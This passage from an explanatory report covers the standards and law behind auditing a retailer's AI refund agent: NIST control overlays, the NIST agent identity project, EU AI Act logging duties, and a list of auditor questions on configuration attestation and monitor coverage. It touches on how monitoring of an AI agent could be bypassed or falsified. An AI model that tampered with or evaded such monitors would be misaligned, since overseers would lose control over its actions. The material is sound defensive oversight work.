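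These controls would cover much of the work if the retailer counted prompts and tool descriptions as components, but the catalogue leaves that decision to the organization. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) announces a volume that will adapt the controls to agents, with the whole series due to be final in 2027. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page, renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft of that volume.

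NIST's project on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware or software. Their concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, was still inviting comments in November 2026, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The initial plan leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, and the payment provider might regard the refund agent as one of these.

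The EU AI Act creates legal duties mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It triggers a new assessment, and if another company makes the change, that company takes on the provider's duties. An unplanned edit to a prompt could qualify, but the Act doesn't require a digest or an attestation to show that no edit was made.

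The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer's payment provider or auditor may ask for more evidence than the law requires.

### Questions for an auditor

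An auditor should ask for a demonstration wherever possible, because a written procedure doesn't show that anyone has connected the software. The following questions would test most of the retailer's system:

1. Here is a refund that I picked at random. Which configuration issued it, and who had approved that configuration?
2. Who measured the configuration, and who could have falsified the result?
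3. Which parts of the agent does the manifest leave out, and who accepted that?
4. What evidence do you have of the model version, apart from the provider's word?
5. How many comparisons did the monitor make yesterday, and when did it last catch a planted change in each component?
6. What happens to a refund if I disconnect the monitor now?
7. Can you reinstall a withdrawn version while I watch?
8. After your last real mismatch, how long did the agent keep its access, and how did you find the actions it had taken?
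9. Which credentials and network traffic can't you match to a registered agent?
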